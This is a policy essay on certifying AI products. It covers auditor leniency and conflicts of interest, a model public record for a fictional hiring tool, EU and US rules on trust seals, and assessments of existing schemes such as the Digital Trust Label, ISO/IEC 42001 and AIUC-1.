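Pensamiento and Valdés tested the effects of choosing and paying the auditor separately in a laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*. Some participants played firms and others played auditors, who saw imperfect evidence about a firm's practices and reported whether those practices were good or bad. In the first study, which had 100 auditors, 74% of reports were favourable when firms chose and paid the auditor, compared with 60% when firms only paid and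 64% when they did neither. The evidence was equally favourable in all three groups.

A second study found a smaller gap (69%, 64% and 62%), which was not statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for differences between the participants. The gap was wider when the evidence pointed to bad practices. Auditors whom the firm had chosen and paid still gave a favourable report 42% of the time, compared with about 20% in the other two groups. Auditors whom firms had chosen seem to have been returning a favour, since they did not generally think better of those firms.

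Firms that could choose their auditor also preferred lenient ones. When a firm had to pick one of two auditors, it chose those with more than 80% favourable reports in 65% of cases, and stricter ones in only 34–42%.

The participants were mostly about 20 years old and played for tokens, while a certification body might risk years of income by refusing a client. Payment alone may therefore matter more in real life, as the factory audits suggest. But the experiment also suggests that having the foundation choose Fennick's auditor might remove much of the pressure to be lenient, even if Fennick still paid the fee.

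### How an honest certifier can profit from a vague label

The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a certifier that never lies may still earn more by telling buyers very little. In the model, sellers know the quality of their products but buyers do not. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly, and it announces in advance what it will charge and reveal.

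Suppose five companies sell hiring tools worth £0, £25,000, £50,000, £75,000 and £100,000 to a buyer, and buyers assume any unlabelled tool is the worst one. If the certifier gives all five the same label, buyers will pay the average value, £50,000, for each. The label is then worth £50,000 to every company, so the certifier can charge that much and collect £250,000 in total.

If the certifier published each tool's true value instead, the companies with the worst tools would not pay for certification. With one fee for everyone, the certifier could collect at most £150,000, for example by charging the best three companies £50,000 each. The makers of the best tools would prefer full disclosure, but they still buy the vague label because buyers would treat their tools as worthless without it.

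If some of the tools did more harm than good, the certifier would earn the most by refusing only those and giving all the others the same label. A certifier can therefore profit from a low pass mark without being corrupt.

This result depends on having only one certifier and on buyers assuming the worst about unlabelled products. Buyers of AI may not yet do this, since Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but in the model buyers know exactly what each certifier reveals. If buyers cannot tell a demanding label from an easy one, certifiers may compete for applicants by being lenient.

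### When reputation keeps certifiers strict

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, notes that several papers have found that ratings depend on who pays for them. It also describes the counterargument that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth risking it. Certifiers are usually defended on the same grounds, because they need people to believe their labels.

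Reputation is enough to keep a certifier that cares only about money honest if q·L is greater than g, where g is what a false pass earns, L is what the certifier would lose if exposed, and q is the chance of exposure. If a false pass earns £30,000 and exposure would cost £1 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 3%. Bias in hiring rarely comes to light, so for Fennick's tool the chance might be only 1%. The expected loss would then be £10,000, and the certifier would profit from the false pass.

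If applicants choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency can even win an auditor business, as Duflo and colleagues argue it did under Gujarat's old system. In separate work, they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more under the same system. But so many readings were false that too few clients can have valued accuracy to keep reporting accurate overall.

Reputation should work best where failures soon come to light and the people harmed can take their business elsewhere. It may also work better in a market with only a few auditors, each with a well-known name to protect. But Duflo and colleagues cite recent American experience as evidence that even such markets need oversight.

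### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Suitability for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Applicants look for a lenient auditor | Some auditors may not suit the system | Good for common tools, poor where few firms are qualified |
| Pooled fees | Auditors depend on single clients | Administration, and flat fees that may not fit complex systems | Good if there are many applicants |
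| Rotation | Auditors become too familiar with the client | New auditors need time to learn the system | Good for individuals, harder for firms |
| Re-checks | Auditors can misreport unnoticed | A second audit for part of the sample | Good if the tested version and its data still exist |
| Liability | Auditors lose little from a false pass | Insurance, lawsuits and perhaps fewer auditors | Poor while harm is hard to trace |
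| Public auditors | Auditors depend on private clients | Public money and scarce staff | Limited by the shortage of experts |

For Fennick's label, the foundation could draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, leaving out any with ties to Fennick. This would be much harder for the most advanced AI models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, many experts on these models hold equity in the companies that develop them, so excluding people with ties could leave only one firm to draw from. Large auditors can subcontract work to specialists where they lack expertise, but *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the effect on rigour and independence as unclear. The foundation would have to check the subcontractors' ties too. It also could not stop Fennick from applying for a different label with easier rules.

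Pooled fees may only move the conflict of interest from the auditor to the scheme owner. In the Gujarat experiment, the pool contained money raised for the study. A label's pool would come from applicants, so the scheme owner would lose income if strict auditors drove them away. Losing one applicant would matter much more to a scheme with three applicants than to one with 200.

Gujarat's old audit system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but auditors still filed false reports. Rotating firms does little to prevent this if the next auditor also needs to please the client. Rotating individual auditors within a firm is cheaper than changing firms, and might prevent the small drop in recorded violations that Short and colleagues found when auditors returned to a factory. Duflo and colleagues' suggestion of assigning auditors for more than a year makes sense for AI systems that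 take a long time to understand.

Re-checks should be easier for many AI systems than for factories, because a saved copy of Fennick's tool can score the same CVs again, while a plant's pollution changes from day to day. Suppose a certification body audits 15 tools a year and wrongly passes three. If the foundation re-checks three of the 15 at random, it has a 52% chance of picking at least one of the false passes. Over three such years, the chance rises to 89%.

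Re-checks need precise rules to be fair to auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules on hiring tools let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could make different choices and reach different results, so a re-check would not show whether the first had been lenient.

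*Who Audits Whom* warns that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it audits is likely to have the same blind spots. An AI re-checker built on the same model as the auditor would probably share its blind spots too. If the auditor and re-checker each miss 20% of faults, both will miss 4% of faults if their misses are independent, but 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The foundation should therefore have a person or a different model do the re-check.

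Having two firms share every audit would go further than re-checking a sample. *Mandated joint audits* (2026) finds that compulsory joint audits of company accounts cost more and improve quality, measured by how readily auditors warn that a company may fail. In AI, joint audits would take up more of the few qualified auditors than re-checking would.

Liability also depends on somebody discovering the false pass. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification under the old system, but this deterred few because hardly anyone checked their work. India's 2025 rules let the government ban auditors permanently for falsifying or concealing data, but this too will deter few unless someone repeats the measurements. A rejected candidate who wanted to sue Fennick's auditor would first have to find out that the tool was biased, and then show that the audit had contributed to the rejection.

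Public auditors do not need to win clients, but using them for every audit would be expensive. The Gujarat researchers also studied more frequent government inspections. In their grant report on Grantome, they describe the improvement as modest and costly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. A small public team might do more good by re-checking private auditors' work.

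For Fennick's label, the foundation could combine random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks of one audit in five. If an audit and a re-check each cost £30,000, the re-checks would add an average of £6,000 per applicant. A scheme for the most advanced models would gain less from random assignment, but it could still fix the fee in advance and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

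## Writing the public record behind a label

An employer running every check described so far on Fennick's label would have to question the foundation, the certification body, the accreditation body and Fennick itself, and the next employer would have to ask the same questions again. The foundation could answer them once for all employers by publishing a record for each certificate.

Lam and colleagues note that the results and procedures of most AI audits are not published, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. They warn that people who cannot see how an audit worked have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then want somebody to audit the auditor. The foundation should therefore make consent to publication a condition of applying, before anyone knows the result.

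### What the record should contain

| Field | Why an outsider needs it | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Awarder:** legal names of the scheme owner and certification body | To look them up in public registers | "Certified by independent experts" |
| **Awarder:** accreditation, with a link to its schedule | To see whether it covers this label | "Fully accredited" |
| **Criteria:** text, tests and accepted evidence | To know what a pass means | "The tool treats everyone fairly" |
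| **Criteria:** drafters, their employers and past versions | To judge whose interests shaped them | "Developed with industry leaders" |
| **Weighting and pass rule:** weights, minimums, vetoes and threshold | To recalculate the result | "A holistic assessment" |
| **Weighting and pass rule:** scores and the counts behind them | To see how narrowly the system passed | "Passed" |
| **Auditor:** name and ties to the applicant | To judge the pressure to be lenient | "The auditor is independent" |
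| **Auditor:** who chose them, and any earlier refusals | To detect a search for an easy audit | No entry |
| **Auditor:** days spent and access given | To judge what the audit could have found | "A rigorous process" |
| **Scope:** product, use and country | To see whether it covers the buyer's own use | "Fennick's AI" |
| **Version:** number, and which changes end the certificate | To match the certificate to the tool on sale | "Latest version" |
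| **Dates:** test data, award, next check and expiry | To spot an outdated result | "Certified since 2026" |
| **Limits:** what the auditor did not test or could not see | To avoid reading too much into the label | "None" |
| **Complaints:** address, deadline, who decides and past outcomes | To report a fault and see whether reports have any effect | "Please contact Fennick" |

Scheme owners will be most tempted to say little in the last two fields, limits and past outcomes. Every audit has limits, so an entry of "none" suggests that the auditor did not think about them. Past outcomes matter because a scheme can accept complaints for years without acting on any. TRUSTe published its figures, so Edelman could show that none of 3,416 complaints had led to a required change.

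### A record for Fennick's tool

All the names and figures in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Awarder | Scheme owner: Ostrey Foundation. Certification body: Marlowick Certification Ltd, accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 for this scheme |
| Criteria | Version 2.1, 35 criteria in four areas. Drafting panel of 11, of whom four worked for suppliers of hiring tools. Full text, names and comments on a linked page |
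| Pass rule | Each area counts for 25%. The average must reach 80 and each area 60. Veto: women's shortlisting rate must be at least 80% of men's |
| Results | Security 90, data protection 85, reliability 80, fair treatment 70. Average 81.25. Shortlisted: 250 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women (84%) |
| Auditor and ties | J. Abara, drawn at random by the foundation. No shares in Fennick. Fennick's group paid Marlowick £42,000 this year, 2.1% of its income |
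| Earlier attempts | Refused in June 2026, when version 3.3 shortlisted women at 71% of the men's rate |
| Work done | Nine days, three of them on fair treatment. Recalculated the rates from original records. No access to the model's code |
| Scope and version | Version 3.4, ranking applicants for office jobs in Britain. Retraining suspends the certificate until a new test |
| Dates | Applications from September 2025 to August 2026. Awarded 2 November 2026, next check May 2027, expires 1 November 2027 |
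| Limits | Did not test interview rates, age or disability |
| Complaints | To the foundation, which replies within 30 days. Three received about this tool, one upheld |

An employer who cares most about bias can double the weight of fair treatment. The average then falls to 79, and the tool would have failed. Readers can also use the counts to calculate how uncertain the result is. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two shortlisting rates runs from about 72% to 99%. The tool's true ratio could be below the 80% minimum, and some of the improvement since June may have been luck. Nobody outside could work this out from a record that gave only "84%, pass".

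### The mark, the linked page and the audit report

The mark has room for very little, so it should show the scheme's name, a few words on what the auditor tested, a certificate number and a code that opens the record. A candidate learns more from "CV ranking tested for sex bias" than from "Trustworthy AI", and the first takes up hardly more space.

The properties shown on a label also influence what people pay attention to. *Bridging the Communication Gap* reports interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about prototype labels that displayed a model's accuracy, speed, robustness and energy use. When discussing the labels, the interviewees spoke about energy as often as accuracy, though they had said less about energy when describing what they needed from AI in general. The interviewers had asked about each displayed property, which probably explains part of the shift. Still,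 if a label showed encryption but not bias, buyers would probably ask more about encryption. Designers should also avoid subtle signals, since several interviewees didn't notice that the icons were colour-coded until they saw a second label.

The record belongs on the linked page, which should open with a short summary in plain language. The page's main readers are procurement staff, journalists, consumer groups and Fennick's competitors, who have a strong motive to look for mistakes. Many professional readers lack the expertise to follow a more detailed account. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject.

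The audit report is for researchers, other auditors and specialists at large customers who want to check the auditor's reasoning. Lam and colleagues would require it to give the result for every criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also describe the algorithm, the auditor's work and the level of assurance. Lam and colleagues borrow two levels from financial auditing: "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute, and "limited" assurance, which rests on less evidence. A buyer who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell which level the auditor gave.

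### If consumers read none of it

Most consumers will never open the record, judging by Amtivo's survey on trust marks. But the few who do can protect the rest if someone acts on what they find. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 would open Fennick's record and notice that it covers version 3.4 while the website sells version 4. Among 2,000 visitors, the chance that at least one would notice is 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). In a real case, a single researcher, Edelman, could test the TRUSTe seal only because the list of certified sites was public.

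Large customers can also read the record on other people's behalf. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. Business customers began to demand SOC 2 reports from suppliers, and the standard spread without any law requiring it. Employers could similarly refuse to buy a hiring tool without a full record. This would help job candidates less than employers, who may care more about lawsuits and leaked files than about a bias nobody can prove.

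Expert readers can catch only errors that are visible in the record. If an auditor conceals some shares in Fennick, the entry on ties will look normal. A long record could also do harm, because extra text about a label can raise trust among people who never check it. The foundation should therefore verify a sample of entries itself, for example by comparing declared ties with company registers.

### Trade secrets, security and small firms

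Fennick can keep its ranking method secret and still publish how many men and women it shortlists. Most of the record concerns the result and the people who checked it, so it reveals little that a competitor could copy. The record can also omit client names, as long as it includes the number of employers that supplied data. If a group has only a few applicants, the auditor should merge it with another group or withhold its figure, so that nobody can identify individual candidates.

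Security findings need more care because a precise description of a weakness helps attackers. The certification body should refuse the certificate until Fennick fixes any serious weakness. For smaller weaknesses, the record could give their number and the deadline for repairs, then add the details once they are fixed. Unused test cases should also stay secret so that applicants can't tailor their systems to them.

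Companies may fear lawsuits more than copying. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call disclosure a "double-edged sword", because a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a competitor that discloses nothing avoids these risks. A compulsory record would put all of a scheme's label holders in the same position, but Fennick would still reveal more than a rival without a label. Only demand from buyers can outweigh this disadvantage of voluntary certification, unless the law makes every supplier publish.

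Preparing the record costs little. If it took Fennick three days at £500 a day, it would add 5% to a £30,000 audit. The audit is the bigger burden, at 6% of a year's revenue for a company that earns £500,000 but only 0.06% for one that earns £50 million. The foundation can help by completing the six fields that hardly differ between applicants (legal names, accreditation, the two on criteria, the pass rule and complaints) and by charging small companies less. It should not let small companies skip the fields on ties and limits, because a biased tool harms the candidates it rejects just as much when a small company makes it.

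### Redacted reports and confidential access

Lam and colleagues accept that audit results may be published in a restricted form to protect security and intellectual property, as long as readers can still tell whether the system complied. The applicant should be able to request redactions, but the certification body should decide whether to allow them. Every redaction should be visible and marked with a reason and an end date, such as "open security fault, until March". At least the scope, the result for each criterion, the auditor's ties and the limits should never be redacted.

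Even with a carefully redacted report, outsiders have to rely on the auditor's word, as researchers found with the public versions of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Somebody independent should therefore be able to read the full text. The audit contract can let regulators and the accreditation body do so without Fennick's permission, provided they keep its secrets. The foundation could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. A regulator who receives a copy two years later can then check that it is the original.

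Confidential access does little for the public if the regulator reads the report and says nothing. The regulator could publish one sentence stating whether the hidden passages support the award. This would reveal no secrets and would give Fennick and the auditor a reason to keep the public version honest.

### A legal model from sustainability labels

EU law already demands parts of such a record for another kind of label. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established the label or it is based on a certification scheme. A sustainability label is any voluntary trust or quality mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. To count as a certification scheme, a scheme must rely on third-party verification and meet these conditions:

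- it publishes its terms, including its requirements
- it is open, on fair and equal terms, to every company willing and able to comply
- its owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders
- it has procedures for non-compliance, including suspension or withdrawal of the label
- a competent third party, independent of both the scheme owner and the company, monitors compliance by an objective procedure

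A company has to check the scheme's published terms before it displays the label, so it has its own reason to demand a proper record from the scheme owner.

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is not legally binding, interprets the last condition to mean that the scheme owner and the monitoring body must be separate legal entities, even if an international standard would allow them to be the same. Fennick's label would pass because the foundation leaves certification to another organisation. The Danish label that Cihon and colleagues described would fail because one organisation would set the criteria and carry out the audits.

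The rules have applied since 27 September 2026, with no extra time for labels already on the market. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, calls them stricter and more prescriptive than the previous ones. The EEB, a network of environmental groups that supports the law, reports in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU had very weak verification or none, a weakness the rules are meant to address. It also says that too many member states are late in writing the directive into national law. Directives normally bind companies only through national law, so the ban may be hard to enforce in those countries for now.

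The directive does not cover AI labels as such. A mark for accuracy or cybersecurity does not concern environmental or social characteristics, so it falls outside the definition. A fairness mark is less clear-cut, because the directive's examples of social characteristics include equal treatment and gender equality. If a company sold job seekers an app with a "fair AI" mark, a court might treat the mark as a sustainability label. Even then, the directive would not apply to Fennick's sales to employers, because it covers only marketing to consumers, unless a member state had extended the protection to businesses.

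The directive is a better model for disclosing who awards an AI label and where its criteria come from than for the rest of the public record. It does not expressly require a scheme to publish how it weights its criteria, each product's results or the auditor's fees, so an AI version would need to require these too. It also lets schemes set their own requirements, so a scheme with very easy criteria could comply.

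### Rules on misleading seals

General marketing laws also already apply to AI labels. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) prohibits companies from showing consumers a trust mark without the necessary authorisation. It also bans them from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product, and from claiming an approval while breaking its terms. The directive blacklists these practices, so authorities do not have to show that a practice influenced anyone's purchase. A company that kept an AI label on a consumer app after losing its certificate would be an obvious target for enforcement.

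Subtler deception requires a case-by-case assessment. A company may not mislead consumers about its product's test results if this is likely to affect their decisions. Advertising version 4 with a label for version 3 could break this rule. The 2024 directive also blacklisted presenting a legal requirement for every product in a category as a special feature of one product. Once the AI Act's rules for a category apply, a seal that promotes a consumer product only for meeting them could break this ban.

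Fennick's advertising to employers comes under a separate EU directive on misleading advertising between businesses. An employer who suspects that Fennick's label is false therefore has a legal route, but cannot rely on the blacklist for consumer marketing.

In the United States, the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices covers seals of every kind, and the FTC used it to act against TRUSTe. The agency's most detailed advice on seals is in its Green Guides, which deal only with environmental claims. eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, a section of those guides, treats it as deceptive to misrepresent, even by implication, that an independent third party has certified a product. A seal may also count as an endorsement, and the company must then disclose its material connections with the certifier, but not a reasonable certification fee if that is the only connection. A public record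 should still show the fee as a share of the certifier's income.

The FTC's *Green Certification Examples* contrasts two invented seals. The first carries only the claim that an institute has approved a product as green, which may be deceptive because it does not convey the basis for the certification. The second adds that the product is biodegradable, recyclable and compostable, and is acceptable if this is true. An "Approved Fair AI" seal has the same fault as the first. The FTC has also drafted warning letters to certifiers, including a 2015 template that tells a certifier its environmental seal appears not to follow the FTC's Green Guides. The owner of a certification scheme may therefore have to answer for its seal, as may the companies that display it.

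### What the Digital Trust Council paper asks for

None of these laws would give buyers results they could compare across AI products. In a paper published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues make comparability the first of five requirements for AI certification. The other four are that certifiers examine systems in actual use, measure benefits as well as risks, be independent, and produce a signal buyers can act on. To keep certifiers from gradually coming to favour the industry, the paper calls for public-interest governance, independent oversight, openness about methods and conflicts of interest, and regular reviews of whether certifiers agree with one another. It leaves open who would pay for all this.

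The paper does not explain how to run the reviews of agreement. The foundation could give two certification bodies the same 100 past applications. If each passed 80, and they agreed on 70 passes and 10 refusals, their agreement would be 80%, compared with about 68% if each had passed 80 at random. Of the 20 applicants that one body refused, the other would have passed 10, so a refused applicant would have an even chance of success by switching. The foundation should publish these figures with the record. High agreement would not prove that the bodies are right, because two equally lax ones would also agree.

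One of the three objections the paper answers is that companies lack the evidence certification needs. It replies that leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that a basic tier could use what many responsible companies produce anyway. Higher tiers would require more, so most of the burden would fall on the most ambitious applicants. This reply is convincing for large developers but less so for a company of Fennick's size. It is also hard to reconcile with the demand for proof of benefit, since the paper finds no mature, widely adopted way to measure whether AI helps the people it affects.

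The paper answers those who would prefer regulation by arguing that law should set the minimum and that certification can work while legislators catch up. It cites a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. The third objection is that buyers may not care enough for a label to change anything. The paper grants that price, convenience, speed and brand often decide purchases, so it recommends building certification into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing. For example, an insurer could charge Fennick more if its record showed a narrow pass on bias or a long list of limits.

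## Applying the record to existing labels

Buyers will rarely find a record as full as the fictional one for Fennick's tool. For most real schemes, they have to put the record together from several documents. The table shows records compiled this way for four schemes.

The organisations in the table include SGS, a large testing and certification company listed on the Swiss stock exchange; Know Center, a research company in Graz, Austria; and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup. AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers or issuing refunds.

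The entries are current as of early December 2026. "Not published" means that a search of the scheme's public documents found nothing. The scheme may still have unpublished weights or conflict-of-interest rules.

| Scheme | Awarder | Origin of criteria | Weighting and pass rule | Auditor's ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Label | SGS, after a panel of experts reviews the audit. Panel members: not published | Experts led by the university EPFL, with companies, an audit company and public consultation | The service must meet all 35 criteria, so weights play no part | SGS runs the scheme and audits applicants. Income from each applicant: not published |
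| Trustworthy AI – by Know Center | Know Center | Know Center, drawing on "recognized principles", research and practice. Drafters: not published | Seven areas, with discretion for Know Center. Weights and thresholds: not published | Know Center assesses the system at the research or prototype stage. Paid development work for applicants: not published |
| ISO/IEC 42001, accredited | A certification body such as BSI | International standards committee. Full list of drafters' employers: not published | No weights. A major non-conformity blocks the certificate | The certification body may not offer management system consultancy. Income from each client: not published |
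| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC, with a consortium of companies, universities and others | 51 requirements, some of them optional. Weights and pass marks for the tests: not published | AIUC approves the auditors, tests the agents and sells insurance. The applicant picks the auditor |

### The Digital Trust Label under SGS

The Swiss label used to divide its main roles among different groups. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2023) says that a group led by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, spent two years developing the criteria. An outside auditor then examined each service and reported to the foundation that owned the label. A committee of the foundation checked the report and questioned the auditor where necessary before awarding the label, according to Daily Excelsior's *Swiss foundation offers trust label amid growing digital embrace*.

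In January 2025 the foundation transferred the label to its long-standing auditing partner (SGS, *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label*, 2025). The label is still on sale, but the auditor, a company, now runs the scheme and awards the label. A foundation awarded it when the Swiss interviewees saw it, and only 5.3% of the survey's answers favoured a company in that role.

Some separation may remain. SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification* promises that "a panel of specialized experts" will review the findings after each audit. SGS does not name these experts or their employers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the foundation's old committee still does this work or SGS staff have taken over.

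Whether the panel overrules auditors could make a real difference to a label's reliability. Suppose the auditors pass 90% of compliant services and 30% of non-compliant ones, and 60% of applicants comply. If the panel catches half of the false passes, the chance that a labelled service complies rises from 82% to 90%. If the panel never overrules its colleagues, the chance stays at 82%. Even an independent panel can catch only errors that are visible in the auditor's report.

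SGS employs more than 99,000 people, so it has less reason than a small firm to fear losing one applicant. But applicants may also be customers of its other services. For example, the label includes elements of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and SGS sells certification to that standard. SGS also quotes a fixed price for each label audit, which makes costs predictable for the applicant but means that every extra day the auditor spends on a suspicious finding reduces SGS's profit.

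SGS probably helped write the criteria as well. The OECD's catalogue entry *Digital Trust Label* lists an unnamed audit company and "first-mover companies" among those that supported the label's development, and an SGS manager says SGS supported the initiative from its early stages. Auditors' advice is useful because they know which criteria they can check, but they also have a commercial interest in criteria that are quick to check. The public consultations described in EPFL's *A label for digital responsibility* gave others a chance to object.

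The label's best feature is that a service must meet every criterion to pass, so good encryption cannot make up for unequal treatment of users, as it did for System A under a weighted average. The foundation also published its criteria, with guidelines for interpreting them, so an employer considering a labelled hiring tool can check whether any criterion compares outcomes for men and women.

The edition of the criteria behind a given label is less clear. Swiss Digital Initiative's *2024 Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024) added criteria designed for generative AI, many of which also apply to other AI systems. SGS still advertises 35 criteria, the same number as before the update, and does not explain how the additions fit in. The label is valid for three years, so one awarded in early 2024 could still be in use and be based on the older catalogue. A buyer of an AI product should ask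 for the edition as well as the award date.

### Know Center's seal for prototypes

Know Center's guideline for the Austrian seal took effect on 1 April 2026. It covers seven areas: data protection and security; transparency, explainability and fairness; human oversight; digital sovereignty; economics; sustainability; and digital humanism, which means that AI should serve people.

Most of the entries under these headings are aims that an auditor could not check without further instructions. The entire entry on economics is that more autonomous processes lead to higher productivity. The fairness entry includes the aim of "a sound understanding of bias" but no measure, test or limit. Fennick's tool shortlists women at 84% of the men's rate, and nobody could tell from the guideline whether that is good enough. One of the few precise conditions is that the research must take place in Europe and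 a European company must provide it. That matters for digital sovereignty, but a job candidate cannot learn from it how the tool will treat her.

The guideline sets no weights or thresholds. Know Center can award or withdraw the seal at its discretion, and applicants have no legal right to the seal. Discretion can make a scheme stricter, because a certifier can refuse a system that technically meets every criterion but is plainly harmful. It can also let a certifier overlook a fault. To tell which happens more often, outsiders would need to know the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

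Applicants must meet two conditions. Know Center itself must have assessed the system during the research or prototype phase, and the applicant must monitor the system at regular intervals. The applicant submits a monitoring plan, keeps the results for five years and confirms to Know Center that the monitoring takes place. The guideline does not require it to send in the results.

A prototype has no history of real decisions, so Know Center could not have compared the numbers of men and women that employers shortlisted with it. Know Center lists an "expert review" among the steps for applicants but doesn't say whether the reviewers look at the finished product or only at the earlier assessment. The seal lasts 24 months, so if Fennick retrained its tool every month, up to 24 versions could carry the seal, and Fennick might be the only one to have tested most of them.

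Know Center describes itself as an "independent certification body". How well that description fits depends on what it does in the research phase. If it only examines a prototype that the applicant built, it is doing an ordinary assessment early, when faults are cheaper to fix. If the applicant pays it to build the prototype or design the methods, it later certifies its own work.

Neither of its documents shows which of these is true. The guideline mentions an assessment during the "methods and prototype development phase", which fits both. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 would bar Know Center from certifying products it had designed, but neither document mentions any accreditation. Know Center could easily remove the doubt by stating on its website whether it has done paid work for each seal holder and, if so, what kind.

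### Reading the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the strongest outside supervision of the four. The number of accredited certification bodies is growing. In *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, O'Bannon (2026) reported in July that the American accounting and advisory firm Aprio had become one. The buyer still has to check the scope statement to see which part of the company the certified management system covers.

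Suppose Fennick's certificate carried one of these invented scope statements:

- "Design, development and support of candidate-ranking software by Fennick Ltd, Leeds." This covers the processes behind the tool, so it is relevant to an employer who wants to buy it.
- "Use of AI systems in the finance and customer service departments of Fennick Ltd." This covers AI that Fennick uses itself. It is irrelevant to the buyer, even though the certificate and the logo look the same.
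- "Provision of AI solutions by the Fennick Group." This might cover the tool. The buyer needs to know which companies and products it includes.

The buyer should read the verb in the certificate as carefully as the product name, because a company can be certified for developing, providing or using AI. Careful use of other companies' chatbots is little evidence that a company develops AI carefully. The buyer should also check that the certificate covers the legal entity and site that make the product.

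The statement of applicability comes next. In it, the organisation lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving others out. An organisation does not have to implement every control in the standard's Annex A. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the organisation's own risk and impact assessments help determine which ones it chooses. If Fennick's assessment treated bias as a minor risk, its controls on bias could be limited. The auditor should question an implausible assessment, but a buyer who reads only the certificate cannot tell whether the auditor did so. The certificate usually gives the version of the statement, so the buyer can ask for that version.

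Scopes also change. Under the conditions of EY CertifyPoint, a certification body, a client can expand or reduce its scope. EY CertifyPoint then assesses the new scope, sometimes as part of the next planned audit, and reissues the certificate. A product launched since the last audit may therefore fall outside the scope, and a two-year-old copy of the certificate may show a broader or narrower scope than the current one.

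Even a certificate with a perfect scope does not cover the product's performance. In a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that certificates for a provider do not show that a particular use of AI is properly configured and controlled. AIUC benefits from this argument because it sells a certificate for the AI system itself, but the argument is right, and it applies to Fennick's customers too. Fennick's certificate would be the same for an employer that uses the tool to sort applications for a human to read and for one that automatically rejects everyone in the bottom half.

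### Who wrote AIUC-1

AIUC publishes the text of AIUC-1, so anyone can read its requirements. The July 2026 release has 51, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The company developed AIUC-1 through a consortium. The Cloud Security Alliance, a digital security non-profit, lists Stanford, MIT, the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE, Google Cloud, Cisco, MongoDB and itself among the contributors. The list is incomplete, but the published names include no consumer or civil rights group.

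Some contributors have an interest in the result. The software company Intercom was a founding technical contributor and holds the certificate for its customer service agent, according to Plushcap's *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification*. As with the European standards, such companies bring useful knowledge, but a buyer would want to know whether any of them argued against a requirement that their own agents could not meet. AIUC has not published a record that would show this.

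The certificate's main strength is repeated testing. Six requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months. The tests cover attacks on the system, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's remit, risks that customers define, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. If Fennick updated an agent every month, quarterly tests would include four of the year's twelve versions.

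However, two holders of the certificate may have met different requirements, because AIUC refers to at least five of the 51 as optional in its submission. These include a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review and a way for users to stop or redirect the agent, both of which many employers would consider essential for hiring.

AIUC-1 is also weaker on bias than on security. Two requirements name bias, each time in a list of harmful outputs. The more specific control, monitoring for discriminatory patterns, is optional. The standard gives ToxiGen as an example of a benchmark for the third-party tests. ToxiGen consists of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. It can reveal whether an agent insults people, but an agent could pass such a test and still shortlist half as many women as men.

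### The roles and the insurance interest of AIUC

Under AIUC-1, an outside auditor examines the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also approves the auditors. It calls this "accreditation", but the cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that no body like UKAS supervises it. Zeltser adds that the applicant chooses both the agent to be certified and the auditor. Applicants can now choose from several auditors, including BDO, Grant Thornton and Coalfire, according to the auditing firm Sensiba. A lenient auditor would help an applicant only with the examination of its controls, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

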